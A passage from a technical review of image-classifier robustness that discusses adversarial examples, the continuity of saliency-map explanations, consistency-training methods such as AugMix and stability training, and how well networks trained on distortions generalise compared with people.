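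Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers considerably easier to recognise, which seems to conflict with these results, but the two experiments measured different things. Tramèr and colleagues looked at the final label after a bounded change, mostly in networks trained to withstand changes large enough to turn one digit into another. Feather and colleagues looked at whole representations with no limit on the change, in networks trained to withstand changes that were much smaller relative to the difference between two photographs. Adversarial training can plausibly remove a network's idiosyncrasies and still make it respond less to changes that cross a true class boundary. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and how recognisable the metamers were.

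For photographs, the radius within which a classifier must keep its answer is usually still too small for the meaning of the image to change, but a larger radius could allow it. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at a Euclidean distance of 19, a distance at which random noise is invisible. A network that kept its answer under every change of that size would give both images the same label.

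### Whether unnatural pictures count

The obvious objection to these pictures is that no camera will ever produce most of them. Nearly all possible combinations of pixels look like noise, so a search that starts from noise and stops at the first match will tend to return noise. This objection is weak for Tramèr and colleagues' digits, which people could read, but more serious for metamers. When Feather and colleagues favoured smooth pictures during the search, a standard AlexNet's metamers became more recognisable, though not by as much as with adversarial training.

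In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched only among pictures that an image generator can produce. Their method keeps the network's response for one class, such as "cup", as constant as possible while moving the picture as far as possible from a reference, measured either in pixels or in the representation at a chosen layer. Maximising the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while maximising it at a middle layer changed texture and at a deep layer changed pose or the number of objects.

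Twenty-five people then sorted the pictures into 12 categories. Even with the generator's help, people recognised pictures from a standard ResNet-50 less well than those from an adversarially trained one, so noise is not the only reason people fail. The gap narrowed when the search targeted deeper layers, as the standard network's pictures became easier to recognise and the adversarially trained network's became harder. In the initial tests on the adversarially trained network, the class response fell by 34% on average, so it was not strictly constant.

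Other researchers treat the unnatural pictures as the main point. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, collected pictures to which a network gives one class with a probability above 0.9, starting each search from noise. They measured how many directions the collection spreads in with the participation ratio:

dimension = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

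Here the λs are the variances along D independent directions. If ten of them are equal and the rest are zero, the result is 10. The result was about 10 for photographs of one class in CIFAR-10, and about 3060, out of a possible 3072, for the pictures that a standard network confidently put in that class. For CLIP with full-size pictures, it exceeded 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and a prompt of random letters gave much the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

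Salvatore and colleagues argue that a class that fills nearly the whole space must come close to every picture, which would explain why adversarial examples are so easy to find. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones did have lower dimensions, but even the best stayed at about 250. Some of the pictures resembled the object, but only in the few classes with the lowest dimensions.

The comparison is somewhat lopsided. People still see a cat in a photograph of one with noise added to every pixel, so the photographs in a dataset are only a small part of what people would accept. If a slight change to noise is enough to make a network label it "cat", the images collected this way are still mostly noise and have its high dimension. The figures are better evidence that class regions come very close to random noise than they are of the regions' full shape.

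Insensitivity also occurs with pictures that were not synthesised from noise. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measured how strongly vision-language models reacted when part of a picture was blurred. Across 15 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their scores averaged 0.40, and 0.37 for models from different families. In the pairs examined more closely, errors clustered among the pictures to which both models reacted least. These blind spots are partly shared, whereas the metamers mostly fooled one network at a time. The paper suggests that the similar pretraining of the models' image encoders may be the reason.

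## Whether explanations change as gradually as the image

A classifier can give the same answer for different reasons. As an otter swims past a camera, a network might keep the label "otter" but rely first on the animal's head and later on the water around it. The label would not reveal the switch, and the probability might not either. A saliency map should reveal it, because the map marks the parts of the picture the prediction depends on. Huang and colleagues used images of simple shapes and of faces that gain glasses to test whether such maps change gradually when the picture does.

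### Four ways to make a saliency map

GradCAM uses the network's internal values. It takes the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on from a late layer, usually the last convolutional one, and calculates how steeply the score z for a class rises with the values in each map. The average slope over all positions becomes the weight αₖ of that feature map:

αₖ = average over positions of ∂z / ∂Aₖ

saliency map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

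The ReLU removes everything that counts against the class. The result is coarse because late feature maps have few positions, for example 7 by 7 in a typical ResNet.

The other three methods need only the network's output. They hide parts of the picture and record how the probability of the class changes. RISE does this with thousands of random masks, then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the probability high. LIME divides the picture into patches, removes random combinations of them, and fits a linear formula that predicts the probability from the patches still visible. Each patch's coefficient measures its importance.

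KernelSHAP fits a similar formula but weights the combinations so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory. The Shapley value of a patch is the amount it adds to the probability, averaged over every order in which the patches could appear. Suppose the probability of "with glasses" is 0.1 with both lenses hidden, 0.5 with only the left one visible, 0.7 with only the right one and 0.9 with both. The left lens adds 0.4 if it appears first and 0.2 if it appears second, so its value is 0.3. The right lens has a value of 0.5, and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.8.

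LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same picture can produce different maps. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 pictures and compared the rankings of the ten most important patches. Agreement averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the change between two LIME maps may therefore come from the sampling rather than the picture.

### Definitions for the picture, the classifier and the map

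*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, traces the term "continuity" to Nauta and colleagues, who required similar cases to have similar explanations. Huang and colleagues apply this to meaning. Let x₀ be the original picture, xᵢ the picture after a change of size θᵢ, E(x) the saliency map for x, and D a distance between two maps. Their initial definition requires the map to move farther from the original map as the change grows:

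θᵢ > θⱼ implies D(E(xᵢ), E(x₀)) > D(E(xⱼ), E(x₀))

This works only if the classifier responds properly to the change. If a classifier ignores glasses, a faithful map should stay the same as the glasses appear, but that would be a fault under the definition. Huang and colleagues therefore use three separate definitions for imperfect classifiers.

In a semantic variation from class A to class B, the probability P(H(x) = B) that a perfect observer H chooses B rises whenever θ increases. A classifier is semantically continuous if its confidence in B, P_B(x), also rises whenever θ increases.

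An explainer, meaning a method that produces maps, is semantically continuous if the distance between maps follows the classifier's confidence:

P_B(xᵢ) > P_B(xⱼ) implies D(E(xᵢ), E(x₀)) > D(E(xⱼ), E(x₀))

The size of the change, θ, no longer appears in this last condition, so a map can pass even when the classifier is wrong.

*There is More to Attention* (2025) describes a similar correction to an older stability measure. The older measure is the largest ratio of map change to image change within a small radius, much like a Lipschitz constant. It penalises a map for changing even when the network's output has changed too. A newer measure penalises a map only for changing while the network's behaviour stays the same. Huang and colleagues' condition doesn't cover that case, because it lets the maps of two pictures differ by any amount when the network's confidence is exactly equal for both.

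### Triangles and circles

For the shape experiment, Huang and colleagues used a convolutional network with two hidden layers that distinguished triangles from circles with 100% test accuracy. They treated it as a perfect classifier and applied their initial definition to three kinds of sequence. In the first, an equilateral triangle rotated across 100 pictures. In the second, 100 triangles and 100 circles faded into the background until the shape was unrecognisable. In the third, a circle changed into a triangle across 100 pictures.

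They compared each map with the original map using two distances. Mean squared deviation compares the maps pixel by pixel, and the Wasserstein distance measures how far values must move to turn one distribution into the other. The table gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between these distances and the size of the change.

| Sequence | Distance between maps | RISE | LIME | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
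| Rotation, first 30° | Squared deviation | 0.833 | – | 0.967 |
| Rotation, first 30° | Wasserstein | 0.383 | – | 0.733 |
| Fading contrast | Squared deviation | 0.887 | 0.580 | 0.999 |
| Fading contrast | Wasserstein | 0.788 | 0.580 | 0.926 |
| Circle to triangle | Squared deviation | 0.947 | 0.633 | 0.586 |
| Circle to triangle | Wasserstein | 0.784 | 0.633 | 0.523 |

LIME has no values for rotation because its maps did not change at all. Huang and colleagues think other settings might have fixed this. They also name SHAP among the methods for this experiment, but it is missing from the correlation tables.

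GradCAM did best on rotation and contrast but worst on the change from circle to triangle, the only sequence that leads from one class to the other. Huang and colleagues attribute the low score partly to GradCAM's first few maps, which were empty. If the maps were for the class "triangle", an empty map may be reasonable for a circle, since GradCAM removes all evidence against the class. The low score would then reflect how the test treats empty maps more than a fault in GradCAM.

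The rotation result has a different problem. GradCAM's distances rose and fell over the whole sequence, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the original picture returning after 60°. But an equilateral triangle is upside down at 60° and looks the same again only at 120°, so the distance should grow up to 60° and then shrink. If GradCAM's maps really do return to the original after 60°, they don't distinguish a triangle pointing up from one pointing down. The correlations don't show whether this happens, because they cover only the first 30°.

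Rotating a triangle also preserves its class. If the explanation map turns with the triangle, it will differ from the original map in a pixel-by-pixel comparison, even if the network relies on the same three corners throughout. Rotating each map back before comparing it would show whether the evidence had changed or had only moved.

### Faces that gain glasses

In the face experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 1000 generated faces, half of them with glasses. The network classified all 100 test faces correctly. They then took 48 test faces without glasses and used two image generators, InterFaceGAN and SEGA, to add glasses in 20 equal steps of the control value. Including the originals, this made 1008 images.

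They present one series for each combination of right and wrong answers. The table again gives Kendall's tau, this time between the change in the classifier's confidence and the distance between maps. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Case | Distance between maps | RISE | LIME | GradCAM | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Squared deviation | 0.863 | 0.599 | 0.795 | 0.758 |
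| True positive | Wasserstein | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.795 | 0.716 |
| False positive | Squared deviation | 0.779 | – | 0.923 | – |
| False positive | Wasserstein | 0.600 | – | 0.923 | – |
| False negative | Squared deviation | 0.863 | 0.421 | 0.795 | 0.884 |
| False negative | Wasserstein | 0.884 | – | 0.808 | 0.886 |
| True negative | Squared deviation | – | 0.617 | 0.847 | 0.695 |
| True negative | Wasserstein | – | 0.617 | 0.807 | 0.758 |

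In the true positive, the network recognised the glasses as they appeared, and the maps from RISE and KernelSHAP grew darker and more concentrated around them. In the false positive, the generator had produced frames without lenses, and the network classified the image as "with glasses". All four methods highlighted the area around the brow and the bridge of the nose, which suggests that the network relied heavily on the frame.

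In the false negative series, the network missed glasses that were there. RISE and KernelSHAP increasingly marked the right eye, LIME marked first the hair and later both eyes, and GradCAM marked the left cheek. In the true negative series, the frames again had no lenses, but the network answered "without glasses". GradCAM's maps mostly switched between two patterns, RISE's looked random, and LIME's stayed mostly in the upper right and KernelSHAP's on the eyebrows.

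Huang and colleagues rank GradCAM as the most continuous method overall and KernelSHAP as "a good second". GradCAM was the most dependable in these four series, with a significant correlation in every row. The case for KernelSHAP is weaker because its rank correlations were not significant in the false positive series, and RISE beat it in the true positive series with both distances.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. In the true positive, RISE ranks above GradCAM with squared deviation but below it with the Wasserstein distance. On fading shapes, GradCAM has the higher rank correlation, while RISE has the higher Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. On the change from circle to triangle, RISE ranks first in almost every comparison, but LIME has the highest Pearson correlation with the Wasserstein distance.

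These are also only four series, and Huang and colleagues give no average over all 48. Two of the four show glasses frames without lenses, so a person might not agree that the last picture shows glasses. Twenty pictures form 190 pairs, and each pair in the wrong order lowers Kendall's tau by about 0.01, so GradCAM's lead over RISE in the true-positive series, 0.795 against 0.768, amounts to about three pairs. KernelSHAP's Pearson coefficients in that series, 0.716 and 0.758, are identical to its Kendall coefficients, which may be a copying error.

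### Confident classifiers break the strict definition

A good classifier need not raise its confidence at every step of a morph. The ideal confidence curve is often flat, then steep, then flat again. Once the glasses are obvious, the confidence may be so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 for several pictures in a row, which means the classifier is no longer semantically continuous. Even without rounding, a fall from 0.9999 to 0.9998 would break semantic continuity.

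Saturation also lowers the scores of the maps. Suppose a classifier gives the first ten pictures a confidence near 0 and the last ten a confidence near 1, with tiny random differences within each group. Suppose the maps behave the same way, with one clear change in the middle. The 100 pairs with one picture from each group are all in the right order, but only about half of the other 90 are. Kendall's tau is then (145 − 45) / 190, or about 0.53, even though the maps change where the classifier does, while the Pearson correlation would be close to 1.

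Something like this seems to have happened in the false positive. Huang and colleagues report that once the network's confidence levelled off, the distances for every method except GradCAM became erratic, although the maps still looked consistent. Counting only pairs whose confidence differs by at least, say, 0.05 would remove most of this noise. It would then make sense to check separately whether the maps stay nearly the same wherever the confidence does.

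### Different maps for nearly the same picture

That second check matters because some maps change drastically when neither the picture nor the label appears to change. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used 512 ImageNet pictures that SqueezeNet, a small network, classified correctly. They looked for changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel that would alter the map but not the label. In one example, they moved the focus of the map from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, and the network still labelled the picture "trailer truck".

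Even random changes of 8 steps reduced the average overlap between the 1000 most important pixels before and after to less than 30%. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, so this figure probably overstates the change a viewer would notice.

The three map methods in this experiment depend on slopes at individual pixels. The simplest uses the slope of the class score at each pixel as that pixel's importance. If the picture changes by a small amount δ, the slopes change by roughly Hδ, where H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how quickly each slope changes. In a linear classifier, H is zero and the map is the same for every picture. A network with ReLUs consists of many linear pieces joined so that its output is continuous, but its slopes, and therefore the map, can jump from one piece to the next.

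Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the network rather than the map method, because each map correctly describes the slopes at its own picture. Consistent with this, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training made slope-based maps steadier under random noise without any change to the map method. Ghorbani and colleagues tested none of the four methods that Huang and colleagues compared, so their figures don't apply directly to those methods. GradCAM averages slopes over whole feature maps, which should make it less sensitive to single pixels.

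### Maps that change smoothly but reveal little

A map can also be too stable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change completely. The maps from plain slopes and GradCAM did change, but Guided BackProp, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, produced practically the same maps throughout. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without any training.

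Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so they could only memorise the training pictures. GradCAM's maps changed again, becoming more fragmented. Guided BackProp's maps changed somewhat but still marked plausible parts of the picture. Guided BackProp's failure may depend on the data, though. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided BackProp passed on these.

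This is a serious problem for the shape experiment. An edge detector's output would turn with the triangle, fade with the contrast and change as the circle grew corners, so it would probably score well on all three sequences even though it has no connection to the network. On the faces, its response would grow stronger as the frames became clearer, as would a working classifier's confidence. GradCAM passed the randomisation tests, so its maps are probably not just outlines, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that both GradCAM and RISE were relatively sensitive to changes in the network. Still, repeating Huang and colleagues' tests with random weights would have shown how much of each correlation comes from the pictures alone.

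Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a controlled test of this kind with translucent watermarks on photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats had the watermark. In a second set, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in a third, no images did. Networks trained on the first set clearly used the watermark. Their AUROC (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

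All five methods marked the watermark strongly whenever it was present, even for networks trained without one. Its presence explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while its link to the class in training explained at most 3%. Neither Clark and colleagues nor Ghorbani and colleagues tested GradCAM, RISE, LIME or KernelSHAP. RISE should be less vulnerable, since hiding a watermark that the network doesn't use should barely affect the probability. But glasses are as conspicuous as a watermark, so a map that marks them is weak evidence that the network uses them unless the method has passed such a test.

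Newer stability scores have the same gap. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define an index

reliability = 1 / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the average distance between the original map and the maps after small, harmless changes. They report that slope-based and Shapley-based methods are often unstable. But a method that returned the same map for every picture would get a perfect score of 1, and Sengupta and colleagues present the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness, not a replacement.

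Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this risk in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, which compares 13 methods on eight networks. Attention Rollout, which traces attention through a transformer's layers, gave consistently stable maps but located objects poorly. Rankings of methods on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. GradCAM and its relatives were less stable on transformers in which every patch could attend to every other. Huang and colleagues tested only two convolutional networks, so GradCAM's first place may not extend to transformers.

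### What a good map says about the concept

Huang and colleagues hope that their approach can also measure how well a model abstracts concepts. Only their definition of a continuous classifier addresses this directly, and checking it requires no saliency map. Their definition for maps covers only part of the link between map and classifier. For example, a method could ignore the picture and shade the top left corner in proportion to the classifier's confidence. If the confidence started at its lowest, the distance from the original map would follow the confidence perfectly, but the map would contain no information about where the evidence lies.

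The maps for the false negative are an example of this. GradCAM, RISE and KernelSHAP all correlated strongly with the network's confidence, with coefficients of about 0.8 to 0.9. However, GradCAM highlighted the left cheek and the other two highlighted the right eye, and the correlations can't be used to decide between them.

Even if a map changes with the network's confidence and marks the right place, the network may have learned something much narrower than glasses, such as a dark line across the nose. The frames without lenses suggest that this is a real possibility. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) gives an example of a wrong answer despite a correctly placed map. After a picture of a milk can was rotated, the map still highlighted the can, but the network classified it as a cocktail shaker.

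## Training for consistency, and whether it carries over to new changes

Unlike ordinary training, several methods directly train a network to treat similar pictures alike. Discussions of these methods often conflate three claims: that more consistent networks are more accurate, that training for one kind of consistency improves others, and that a consistent network has understood the class. Any of these could be true without the other two, so each needs its own evidence.

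### What each method asks of the network

Data augmentation trains a network to give the correct label to altered copies of a picture. If L(x, y) is the ordinary loss for a picture x with label y, the network also trains on L(x′, y), where x′ is a shifted, rotated or recoloured copy. Engstrom and colleagues found that training with random rotations and shifts helped greatly on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures.

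Stability training asks for a similar output on the copy. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, made each copy by adding random noise to the pixels, and used the loss

loss = L(x, y) + α × D(x, x′)

D(x, x′) = −Σₖ pₖ(x) log pₖ(x′)

D is small if the network gives the noisy copy the same probabilities as the original. The formula is a cross-entropy, although the paper calls it a KL divergence, so D is also smaller if the network is more confident about the original. D does not use the correct label. But when the network is already confident and right about the original, D is almost the same as the ordinary loss on the copy. The method then differs from augmentation mainly in the weight α, for which Zheng and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1.

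That difference mattered in a task where a network ranked pictures by similarity. Augmentation with strong noise lowered the network's score from 7,312 to 5,065, whereas stability training raised it slightly, to 7,368. On ImageNet, stability training left an Inception network's accuracy almost unchanged (77.9% against 77.8%) and raised its accuracy on heavily compressed JPEG files from 61.1% to 67.9%. Wu and colleagues' penalty on logit distances has the same structure as stability training.

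AugMix, from Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, also compares outputs but uses more varied copies. It applies one to three random operations, such as a rotation or a small shift, to a picture, does this three times, and blends the results with each other and with the original. The loss compares the probabilities p for the original with p′ and p″ for two such copies:

loss = L(x, y) + λ × JS(p, p′, p″)

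JS = ⅓ × (KL(p, M) + KL(p′, M) + KL(p″, M))

Here M is the average of the three lists, and KL(p, M) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / Mₖ). Suppose the network gives "otter" a probability of 0.9 for the original and one copy but 0.3 for the other copy, with "beaver" taking the rest. M is then 0.7 for "otter" and 0.3 for "beaver", and JS is about 0.19. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) gives the usual weight as λ = 12, which raises the JS term to 2.3. The ordinary loss for the original is only 0.1, so disagreement between copies can add a large loss even if the network labels the original correctly.

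Mixup asks for outputs that vary linearly between pictures. It blends the pixels of two training pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion m:

x = m × x₁ + (1 − m) × x₂

loss = m × L(x, y₁) + (1 − m) × L(x, y₂)

For a blend of 70% dog and 30% cat, the loss is lowest when the network gives the two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

Adversarial training asks for the correct label under the worst small pixel change δ:

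loss = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)

In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, adversarial training made the network much more accurate on attacked pictures but slightly less accurate on clean ones. The drop in accuracy on clean pictures is often much larger. Finding the worst change to each picture also makes training roughly ten times slower.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, averaging results over four architectures. The corrupted images cover 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Flip probability was measured on gradual sequences like those of ImageNet-P. AutoAugment augments the training data with operations chosen by an automatic search, but the researchers excluded any that overlap with the corruptions.

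| Training | Error, clean | Error, corrupted | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 4.3% |
| AutoAugment | 5.0% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 2.2% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

On clean pictures, Mixup widened the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 5.7 to 13.9 points, which the table does not show.

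AugMix did best on both kinds of altered picture without losing accuracy, but its consistency term accounts for only part of the improvement. For one of the four architectures, standard training had an error of 26.9% on corrupted pictures. Training on blended copies without the consistency term reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the term reduced it to 11.2%, so most of the improvement came from the variety of the pictures.

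### Networks that beat people on one distortion only

A method that makes a network steady under noise may not make it steady under blur. The best-known test of this is *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues. They first compared people with three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures: GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Across 12 experiments and 82,880 trials, people saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain. They then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. For the networks, the experimenters added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category.

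Most of the distortions were applied at several strengths. Contrast, for example, fell from 100% to 1% in eight levels. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and false-colour pictures. People did slightly better at low contrast and under two other distortions, and much better under noise, blur, rotation, the removal of coarse structure, and three distortions that scramble the picture locally.

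The networks' wrong answers also became lopsided as the distortions grew stronger. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 called almost everything a bottle, while people's answers remained spread over the 16 categories. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier version of the work, suggests this happens because networks treat noise as part of the object's texture, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object.

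Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks like ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted pictures. A network trained on a single distortion consistently beat people on that distortion by a large margin. The architecture can therefore cope with noise or blur if the training data contain it. On other distortions, this training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes made performance worse.

The clearest failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a different random amount to every pixel. A network trained on either kind was close to chance on the other. Training on more distortions hardly helped. Two networks were each trained on eight distortions and reached high accuracy on all of them, but one was trained without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. On the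 missing noise, their accuracy was only 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for chance and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

Two details of the design weaken the comparison slightly, but neither comes close to explaining the fall in accuracy from over 70% to near chance. The experimenters always added uniform noise to greyscale pictures at 30% contrast, so the untrained network was tested on a combination of changes it had never seen together. They also had no formal human results for salt-and-pepper noise, only informal comparisons suggesting that people would do about as well on it as on uniform noise.

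These results seem to conflict with those of Zheng and colleagues, whose network trained on noise and improved on JPEG files. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, also report that stability training improved robustness to distortions absent from training, over a broader range than data augmentation did. The strength of the distortion may explain much of the difference. Even without stability training, Zheng and colleagues' network classified 61% of the heavily compressed pictures correctly, so making its output slightly less sensitive to changes in each picture could correct many of the remaining errors. A slight reduction in sensitivity is unlikely to be enough when the noise is strong enough to bring a network close to chance.

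### What variety and scale changed

AugMix shows that the benefits of training can carry over to new changes if the training changes are varied enough. Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that resembled the 15 test corruptions, yet the network trained with AugMix made fewer errors on all of them. Its labels also changed less often in the gradual sequences of ImageNet-P. The table shows how often a ResNet-50's labels changed (its flip rate), as a percentage of AlexNet's rate.

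| Sequence | Similar change in training? | Standard | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding sideways | Yes | 43 | 25 |
| Rotation | Yes | 53 | 32 |
| Motion blur | No | 62 | 30 |
| Snow | No | 66 | 38 |
| Brightness | No | 65 | 46 |
| Gaussian noise | No | 57 | 46 |

The largest improvement was for motion blur, which was not one of the training operations. But a picture blended with slightly shifted copies of itself looks rather like motion blur, so this change may not have been entirely new to the network. The improvement was smallest for noise, which resembles none of the training operations. On sliding pictures, AugMix also did better than Zhang's blurred pooling, which had a flip rate of 34%.

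*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the Tübingen group's earlier comparison on a larger scale, testing 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches and silhouettes. The best networks now matched or beat people on most of the sets. Training set size made the biggest difference. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures did far better than those trained on ImageNet's roughly one million, and a large vision transformer trained on 14 million exceeded people's average accuracy.

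The choice of augmentation mattered too. Networks trained with SimCLR, a label-free method, did unusually well under uniform noise, although their training used crops, colour changes and blur but no noise. Networks trained with labels on images augmented the same way did just as well, so the gain came from the augmentation, not the label-free method.

Adversarial training had the opposite effect. The more strongly a network was trained against small pixel changes, the worse it performed on random distortions, and a 90° rotation reduced accuracy by 50%. Similarly, Engstrom and colleagues found that such training hardly helps with rotations and shifts, and Dunn and colleagues found that it harms robustness to coarse changes made by an image generator. However, adversarially trained networks did slightly better than standard ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

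Pictures collected from the web already include noisy, blurred and badly compressed ones, so a network that copes well with blur after training on a large web dataset may simply have trained on blur. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found web pictures that closely resemble the standard corruptions. They therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even online, such as rebuilding a picture using small photographs as tiles, or cutting it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models and 19 people.

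Models that had scored well on the older corruptions did much worse on these, and differed more from one another. Still, the best models matched or beat the best people. This is better evidence than the 2021 results that training carries over to new changes, because the models had probably never trained on anything similar. We still can't tell from this how models compare with people in general, because Li and colleagues chose the strengths so that either people or a particular vision transformer would do no better than chance at the hardest level, and a different choice of distortions could have changed the ranking.

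Scale has helped less with computed pixel changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that robustness grows only with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same gain. Careful data selection mattered more than volume, and even the best models failed on pictures that people found easy.

The 2018 finding therefore still holds for networks trained on one distortion at a time, and *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still treats it as established. But starting from a network trained on a huge and varied collection of images now often makes such training unnecessary. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) reports that a training method with no distorted images improved robustness to distortions.

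### Why flatter networks are often more accurate

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, looked for a link between how steeply a network's output changes and how well it classifies new pictures. They measured steepness at a picture x by the size of the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every class probability with respect to every pixel:

‖J(x)‖ = √( Σ over classes k and pixels j of (∂pₖ/∂xⱼ)² )

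If faint random noise with variance ε is added to each pixel, the squared change in the probabilities averages about ε × ‖J(x)‖².

Novak and colleagues first followed closed paths through the space of images. The steepness dropped sharply near each digit on a path through three training digits of different classes, but stayed constant along random paths far from any digit. Training had flattened the network only around images like those it was trained on, which fits Azulay and Weiss's idea of partial invariance.

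They then compared thousands of networks on four datasets, nearly all with perfect accuracy on their training pictures. Networks that were flatter at the test pictures made fewer mistakes on them. Four changes known to improve accuracy also made networks flatter: correct labels instead of random ones, augmentation, ReLUs instead of another activation function, and training on small batches of pictures instead of the whole set at once.

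However, all of these networks were fully connected, with no convolutions, and the link is a correlation. Each of the four changes affects a network in many ways, so its effect on accuracy may not come from the flattening. Part of the correlation may also reflect confidence. With two classes, the slope of a probability p with respect to the logits is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Being confident about most test pictures therefore tends to make a network flat there, and confident networks are often right. Consistent with this, the slopes of the logits predicted accuracy less well than those of the probabilities. Some misclassified pictures also had slopes many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones, as expected when a network is confidently wrong.

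Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants for a ResNet-50 gives an upper bound about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope at actual pictures. The network's true Lipschitz constant seems to be much closer to the measured slope than to the bound. In a toy problem small enough to search densely, the steepest slope at a training example was 136, the steepest anywhere was about 144, and the upper bound was 389.

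Networks become steeper during training. In a small fully connected network, the steepest slope at the training examples grew 63-fold, and Khromov and Singh confirmed the trend with larger networks on ImageNet. An untrained network is nearly flat, but it is useless because separating classes requires steep slopes somewhere. In the toy problem, these lay near the decision boundary.

The relation is different among fully trained networks. As Khromov and Singh made convolutional networks wider, the steepest slope rose until the networks were just large enough to fit all their training pictures, then fell. The error on new pictures rose and fell in the same way, a pattern called double descent. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) also reports this match between slope and error. A network with barely enough capacity needs steep slopes to fit every training picture,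 while a larger one can fit them more smoothly. According to Luo and colleagues, why steepness develops as it does during training is still an open problem.

Showing that flatness itself improves accuracy would require changing only the steepness. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) comes close by adding a penalty on steepness to the loss. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed within one point of the baseline over a wide range of targets for the Lipschitz constant. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is a stronger counterexample, because it halved the flip probability but tripled the error on clean pictures. Greater consistency often accompanies greater accuracy, but a training method can increase consistency without improving accuracy, or while lowering it.

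### Whether a consistent network has understood the class

We expect a person who can recognise a dog through uniform noise to recognise it through salt-and-pepper noise too. The specialised networks of 2018 did better than people on one of these kinds of noise but failed on the other. They had evidently learned to classify pictures with one particular kind of noise, and a test with only that noise could not have distinguished this from a more general ability to recognise dogs. Good performance on a new distortion is better evidence of that ability, but a network could also achieve it by using a texture that happens to survive both distortions.

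Comparing individual mistakes gives more information than comparing accuracy. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency, the degree to which two observers are right and wrong on the same pictures beyond what chance would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of pictures if their mistakes were unrelated. If they actually agree on 93%, their error consistency is 0.025 / 0.095, or about 0.26.

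By this measure, even networks that matched people's accuracy made different mistakes. Most networks agreed with one another much more than with people, even when their training was very different. Larger training sets brought networks closer to people on many of the 17 sets of pictures, but not all. Different mistakes make it likely that a network relies on different features from people, which neither its accuracy nor its consistency would reveal, but they don't prove that it has failed to learn a class.

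## What the inner layers keep along a gradual change, and what this says about abstraction

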